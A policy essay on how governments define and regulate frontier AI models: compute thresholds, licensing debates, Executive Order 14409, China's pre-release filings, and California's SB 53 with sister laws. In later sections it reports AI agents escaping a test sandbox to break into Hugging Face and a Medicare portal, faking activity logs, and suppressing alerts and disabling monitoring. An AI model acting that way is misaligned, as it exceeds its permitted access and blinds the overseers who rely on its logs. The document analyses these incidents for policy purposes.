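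California dropped the cost test and kept the compute test. Under the law that took effect in January 2026, a "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A "large" frontier developer, which has more duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Revenue is easy to check because accountants already do so, and including affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue. But revenue only works as a second filter, because on its own it would also cover businesses like supermarkets. It shows which companies can afford to comply and has little to do with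 how dangerous their models are, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing gets the lighter duties even if its model is the best in the world.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because risk comes from how models, hardware and management interact, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. This also avoids much of the trouble over counting models, since a developer that distils, merges and retrains its models every week is still one company, and nobody has to decide which version was the new model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) likewise raised rules centred on developers as a possible answer to the weakening of the EU's compute line. But a company-wide rule can burden harmless products along with dangerous ones, and lawmakers still need a way to choose which companies it covers.

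Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that the number of systems covered would vary with the pace of progress, and that a specialised model could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall. They suggest that a rule could have several triggers, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, and cover any model that meets at least one.

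The US government has tried the second kind. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary, so the label has little effect for now. Because it depends on hacking ability rather than compute, it could cover a small distilled model that is good at breaking into computers, but it would not cover a model that is good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking.

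Keeping the tests secret makes it hard for developers to train a model to do well or badly on them, but it also prevents developers from working out whether the rules cover their model. With a compute threshold, they could calculate this themselves. The order lets them ask the government about models still in development. Any capability trigger also requires a model to test, whereas compute can be estimated before training starts. Capability triggers are also subject to the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe.

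Capability tests can also supplement a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues, whose work Ansari surveys, defend thresholds as practical but accept that they must be combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Evaluations would clearly improve the rules for models above the threshold, because a knowledgeable regulator could quickly exempt the harmless ones. They would help much less with models below it, because nobody has a reason to test them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, but someone must first notice the model.

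### How many models cross the lines, and whether the lines have moved

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, GPT-4 and Google's new Gemini Ultra were probably about the only models above it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. In April 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI, but a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put Epoch AI's count at more than 30. The number is unlikely to have grown that much in a month, and the first figure probably comes from a narrower list. Developers seldom publish their compute, so these counts all depend on outside estimates. The true number is probably well above 30 by now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

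Fewer models have passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with four to five times that much compute, which would make it one of the first.

The EU's 10^25 threshold appears not to have changed since 2023, although almost everyone involved has wanted to change it. The Commission can do so by itself, without reopening the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Erben and colleagues, whose study Ansari cites, recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews. That threshold would exclude Llama 3.1 405B. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons saw a problem with simply raising the threshold. He said many models are probably above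 it already, but DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He wanted to adjust the threshold and use capability benchmarks alongside it.

In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk to a lower-priority list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order is unfortunate, because the criteria would help the Commission identify efficient models that a higher threshold would miss. By April it had still not committed to an update. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

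After its 2025 consultation, the Commission raised the lower European threshold, for counting as a general-purpose model, to 10^23 before it came into use. It did so because academics and non-profit researchers had built some of the smaller models behind its first figure, and it did not think the Act should cover those developers.

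## Licensing and government review before release

A threshold determines which models a rule covers, but the rule may require anything from filing a form to halting development. The longest-running dispute is over licensing, which would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a covered model. No Western government requires a licence for frontier models. China makes companies pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the United States has a voluntary review for models that are unusually good at hacking.

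### How a licence would work

A licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from registration, in which a developer files details of a model mainly so that the government knows about it. A licensing agency has to examine each application against a standard, refuse those that fall short, and punish anyone who goes ahead anyway.

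In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the Senate that a new agency license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. Companies would have to meet safety standards, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit their compliance. That September, two senators from the subcommittee he had addressed, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline that described the procedure in more detail.

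Under their framework, a company would need a licence from an independent oversight body to deploy a sophisticated general-purpose model, or AI for a high-risk use. It would register information about the model and show that it had programmes for managing risk, governing its data, testing before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could audit the company. A company that failed an audit or let its testing lapse would presumably lose its licence, but the outline was too brief to make this clear. It also didn't specify what test result would be good enough, which is the subject of most of the later argument.

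A licence to release a model comes too late for some dangers. Thieves may steal the weights during training, or the developer may use the model only in-house. For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development as well. With no finished model to test, an agency would have to judge the developer's security and its risk assessment for the planned training run. Another approach is to license the company, as a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have done for dominant platforms. Their executives would have certified compliance every year. Guha and colleagues point out that a test based on market power would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

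Supporters of licensing often compare it to drug approval. A vaccine manufacturer sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of how it makes the vaccine and a draft label. The FDA reviews all this, sometimes inspects the factory, and keeps the vaccine off the market until it is satisfied. An AI licence would likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. But a clinical trial measures a particular effect in a particular group of patients, and the vaccine doesn't change after approval. The FDA is also slow. Its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and many frontier models have a successor within that time.

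### Could an agency judge a model?

Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone could write the standard. Safety agencies crash cars in ways that copy common accidents, because they know what people do with cars. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it's hard to say what a pre-release test should copy.

Supporters can reply that a licence could cover only a few severe dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking, and leave uses in hospitals and banks to existing regulators. I think this is a good answer to the objection about unknown uses, but it makes the licence depend on tests for the dangers that are hardest to measure. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework partly avoids this problem by basing the licence on whether the company has a testing programme. An agency can check that much more easily, but a company with an excellent programme can still have a dangerous model.

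Updates make the problem worse, because developers change their models all the time and some changes alter how a model behaves. If every update needed a new licence, developers might delay fixes, but if none did, the licence would soon be out of date. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe planned changes in their first application, so that approval covers limited updates in advance. This advance approval does not cover use in a new setting or on a new group of patients, but people use general models in new settings every day.

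The FDA is also the best evidence on whether a government can staff such a system. It had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. That is a respectable record, but most of these devices do one narrow job. Guha and colleagues doubt that a new AI agency could hire and keep enough people who understand frontier models, and expect it to duplicate the work of specialised agencies. They suggest starting with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision and the regulator learns before it has to make decisions. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States could serve a similar purpose. Governments can't wait for an agency to be fully competent before creating it, because nobody will fund an agency that has no work to do.

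The objection that developers could evade licensing is harder to answer. Sophisticated models can run on ordinary devices, published papers describe how to build them, and small models keep catching up with older large ones. An agency that expected a handful of applications a year could end up with hundreds. A high threshold would keep the number of applicants down, as long as it kept rising, but the agency still could not stop a developer abroad from publishing weights that Americans then download.

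Licensing would also favor incumbents. One study that Guha and colleagues cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.14 billion, and the pharmaceutical industry is notoriously hard to enter. Large AI companies could absorb the cost of an application more easily than a start-up, and Altman's company would have been among the first licensees. Supporters answer that a firm able to pay for a frontier training run can afford the paperwork. That is true, but a long or unpredictable wait could still hurt a start-up with one product, because it would have nothing else to sell in the meantime.

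Guha and colleagues also question whether licensing would reduce the danger at all. They compare the fear of AI-designed pathogens to a 2010 panic over synthetic biology that came to little. In an appendix, they show that Wikipedia gives pointers much like those chatbots gave students in a widely reported exercise on starting a pandemic. If so, controls on laboratories and raw materials would reduce the danger more than controls on models.

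The comparison with an encyclopedia was a fair challenge to the evidence of 2023, but it works less well for hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to, which an encyclopedia cannot do. Requiring a licence for release would not have prevented the break-in, though, because it happened during an internal evaluation.

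### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing from generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these requirements cover nearly every public chatbot. The company does the assessment itself and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which may also test the service. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

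A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks to check for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all.

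Hardly any of this concerns frontier risks. A draft of the standard listed deception and self-replication as risks developers should pay attention to, but it included no test for either. A model could give the approved answer to every political question and still be very good at breaking into computers. China has shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release if it knows what answers it wants. This does little to answer the American objection about standards, because checking an answer about Tiananmen Square is far easier than establishing what a skilled attacker could do with a model.

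### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration had opposed nearly all oversight of this kind until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected companies so they could fix their systems first. The model would be just as useful to an attacker, and the next company to build one like it might release it to the public.

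Officials drafted an order with a 90-day window for government access before release, but the administration abandoned it. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which reduced the window to at most 30 days and made participation voluntary. Under the text published by the White House, the developer of a "covered frontier model" can give the government access to it and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. Officials use the classified hacking benchmark to decide which models are covered. The window ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

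The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reproduces a letter in which five Democratic senators describe what followed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions four days later. OpenAI limited access to its new model,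 GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

The department cited a security concern but did not disclose it. The concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's refusals. The senators accepted that the concern might have been real but objected to case-by-case decisions under unpublished rules. They warned that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. They asked what standard the administration applied, which laws it relied on, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

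Licences usually come with published criteria and appeals. In June 2026 the US government had neither, yet it had the power that opponents of licensing fear, to keep a model off the market. That is an argument for licensing, but opponents can draw the opposite lesson from the same 18 days, that officials with power over releases will use it hastily. Both arguments seem right to me. But the episode undermines the idea that a country without licensing leaves release decisions to companies.

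The voluntary framework has not made the process much clearer. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House outlined the framework to a few technology companies but had still not published it by 10 September. By then, more than two dozen advocates from left and right had asked for its release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

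The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the director of the NSA both set the standard and apply it, arguing that this leaves nobody outside to catch a mistake. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the order has the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security help develop the benchmark. But the director makes the final determination, and the other agencies only advise on it.

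The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not rely on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order gives none, although early access to a powerful hacking model is worth a lot to a bank or a software company.

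### Bills for stronger powers

Several members of Congress want to make review before release compulsory. Warner and two other Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them to the public (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The three senators tried to force a vote on the bill (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026). A Republican objection blocked the attempt, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

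A separate bill that Warner drafted in July sets out in detail how compulsory access could work. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This is close to the definition in Biden's revoked order. The bill has no compute threshold. A new AI Risk Board within NIST would determine which capabilities qualify, and its members would include independent experts and experts employed by AI companies.

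The developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could test it in a secure facility to see what it might do to their systems. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as part of what would be the first federal mandate for access before release. But the requirement is not a licence, because the developer could release the model after the 21 days whatever the NSA had found. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the bill describes as voluntary.

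The penalties are weak too. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue might treat as a cost of doing business. Before any enforcement, a developer would have seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer that had published its weights could not withdraw the copies other people had downloaded. Developers may also object to handing over their weights, because a government store of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies.

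Blumenthal and Hawley have moved from their outline to a bill that comes closer to a real licence. The 2025 bill would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. PYMNTS reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the testing programme's criteria. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

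The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently forbid superintelligence, defined as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or that could plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Development of the most powerful systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release each model, and they would have to open their systems and facilities to regulators. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could have to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders said the penalties are modeled on those for unlawfully developing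 nuclear weapons.

The definition would be hard to apply. A summary of the plan from early September, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, so the sponsors seem to have raised the threshold slightly before they published the bill. A court would still need to know which humans to compare a model with, because beating an average adult at most tasks is much easier than beating a specialist at each. The ban also covers "AI building AI", models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and models that try to deceive people or escape oversight. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar says that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but models already on sale sometimes deceive people in tests, so a literal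 reading of the ban could well cover them.

The bill's supporters, who according to Scripps News include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can argue that a definition requiring proof of superintelligence would apply too late. That justifies forbidding precursors, but not defining them so broadly that prosecutors choose which existing products are illegal. A more practical weakness is that the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, so a hostile president or Congress could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty.

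Other proposals let companies release models by default but give the government a way to intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Senate negotiators discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under this approach, harmless models would not have to wait for approval, and companies could appeal to a judge. But the government would have to find the danger first, and without compulsory access it might learn of a model only when the public does.

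A coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders in September that the government, not the companies, must set binding standards and require independent evaluation. Trump said that existing powers were adequate and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has since proposed independent pre-release audits against standards that NIST would write.

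None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and those that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control the Senate. Their leaders promise comprehensive AI legislation, and the Republican Ted Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Reason reported that Casar has called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority. Any such bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

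## Required disclosure and incident reports

While Congress argued over whether developers should need permission to release a model, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that leave that decision to the company. The company must publish a document describing how it manages the most severe risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's rules are similar, except that companies send most of the paperwork to the regulator instead of publishing it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

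### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much tougher. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

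Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it also covers only the largest models. The two bills differ far more in their requirements than in which models they cover.

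The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills after the veto emphasized transparency more and liability less. The expert group that Newsom convened recommended this direction in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its advice. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the kill switch and the annual audits, and Wiener's office stressed in a California State Senate press release that the bill created no new liability for harm.

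### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals only with "catastrophic risk", which its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers three routes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Most duties apply only to large developers, which exceed both the revenue and compute thresholds.

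A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

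When a company releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

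Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
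- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The list has a gap, because a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model unless the theft harmed someone.

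Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can choose another "reasonable" schedule.

The last main duty protects whistleblowers. A developer may not gag covered employees or punish them for telling the authorities, or the right people inside the company, about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The San Francisco Public Press objects that this leaves out thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and board members. This is a weakness, but the act also preserves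 California's general whistleblower law, under which other employees can report violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team therefore has some protection when reporting that the company broke its framework, but may have none when reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill, which Anthropic supported, is similar in most ways to the other two laws, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

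The European version is the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. The duty to report serious incidents comes from the Act itself, so it binds Meta too.

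| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Sent to the AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
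| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Independent audit | None | One, when a developer first qualifies | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

It isn't clear when incident reporting begins in Illinois. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts it in January 2028, along with the framework and the audits. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* says the act takes effect in January 2027 and gives the January 2028 date only for audits.

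The annual audit is the biggest difference between the three states. An outside firm will check whether the company has complied with its framework, the state will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. TechNet, an industry coalition, complained that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The complaint has some merit, although much of the subjectivity will come from the companies, since an auditor can't reach a precise conclusion about compliance with a vague framework.

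Wiener's office presents public disclosure as California's advantage over Europe, where companies send their safety plans privately to an agency. Publication lets journalists and campaigners catch a broken promise that an understaffed agency might miss. But a company can give a regulator details it would never put on its website, such as exactly how it guards its weights. A law could require a full version for the regulator and a shorter one for everyone else, which is roughly what Illinois has done with its audits.

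### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers end up with better information for the next round of rules.

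The report was written by people close to the policy it describes, one of whom has since joined California's emergency office and another Anthropic. Still, it does not present SB 53 as sufficient. It calls for California to build up independent evaluation, make sure that the government hears about enough serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Some on the free-market right also support starting with transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Both points are sound. A list of compulsory tests written in 2024 would probably have included little about hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework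 risked embarrassment and perhaps a deception case on untested legal grounds, but in California it now breaks a law written to make companies follow their frameworks.

SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The emergency office must review the incident reports that developers send, but the act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand a company's records. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Enforcement therefore depends on whistleblowers, outside watchdogs and the attorney general, who alone can sue for a penalty. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the act against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the regime "foundational but limited".

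### When companies write their own standards

SB 53 specifies which subjects companies must cover but almost nothing about what they must promise. The California State Assembly (2025) analysis acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could both comply while setting very different danger thresholds for the same weapon. As with the voluntary pledges, vague wording is safest for the company, since a promise of "appropriate" testing is hard to break. The 30-day rule on changes is also loose, because a company might weaken a safeguard, release a model that the old safeguard would have held back, and publish the new wording weeks later.

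*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation under the act, which came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, but that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

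OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

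The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for working autonomously. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

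Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and then published its interpretation on the day it wanted to release the model. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. The dispute counts in favour of publication, because the Midas Project could make its case only by comparing two public documents.

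By early December 2026, no court had publicly found a breach of SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the conduct of its agents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

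### What counts as an incident

In August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told legislators that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The agents had injured nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that the law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

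The act's exception is narrower than KQED suggests. It covers only deception that occurs during a test designed to bring it out, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. But according to Mission Local, outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. Even then, a report would have been due only if the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase lawyers could argue about at length. Whether a report was due was therefore less obvious than the state made it sound.

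SB 1047 would have avoided much of this argument. Its reportable incidents included events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one was hurt. Wiener believes it would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right.

OpenAI later reported that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This incident seems to fit the act's deception clause better, since it happened outside any test. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report. CalMatters (2025) pointed out before the act took effect that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office will produce its first anonymised summary in 2027. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was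 "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Meanwhile, the state and the public have learned about incidents in other ways. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters reported it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and most were probably minor. But a reporting law that covers few or none of them gives a state little early warning.

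### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body before turning to the Medicare portal.

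The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and said that it had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. What angered the government was how late it found out:

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
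| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

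The email therefore reached Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented what happened. The Australian government was responsible for part of the remaining delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed with OpenAI, but he also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

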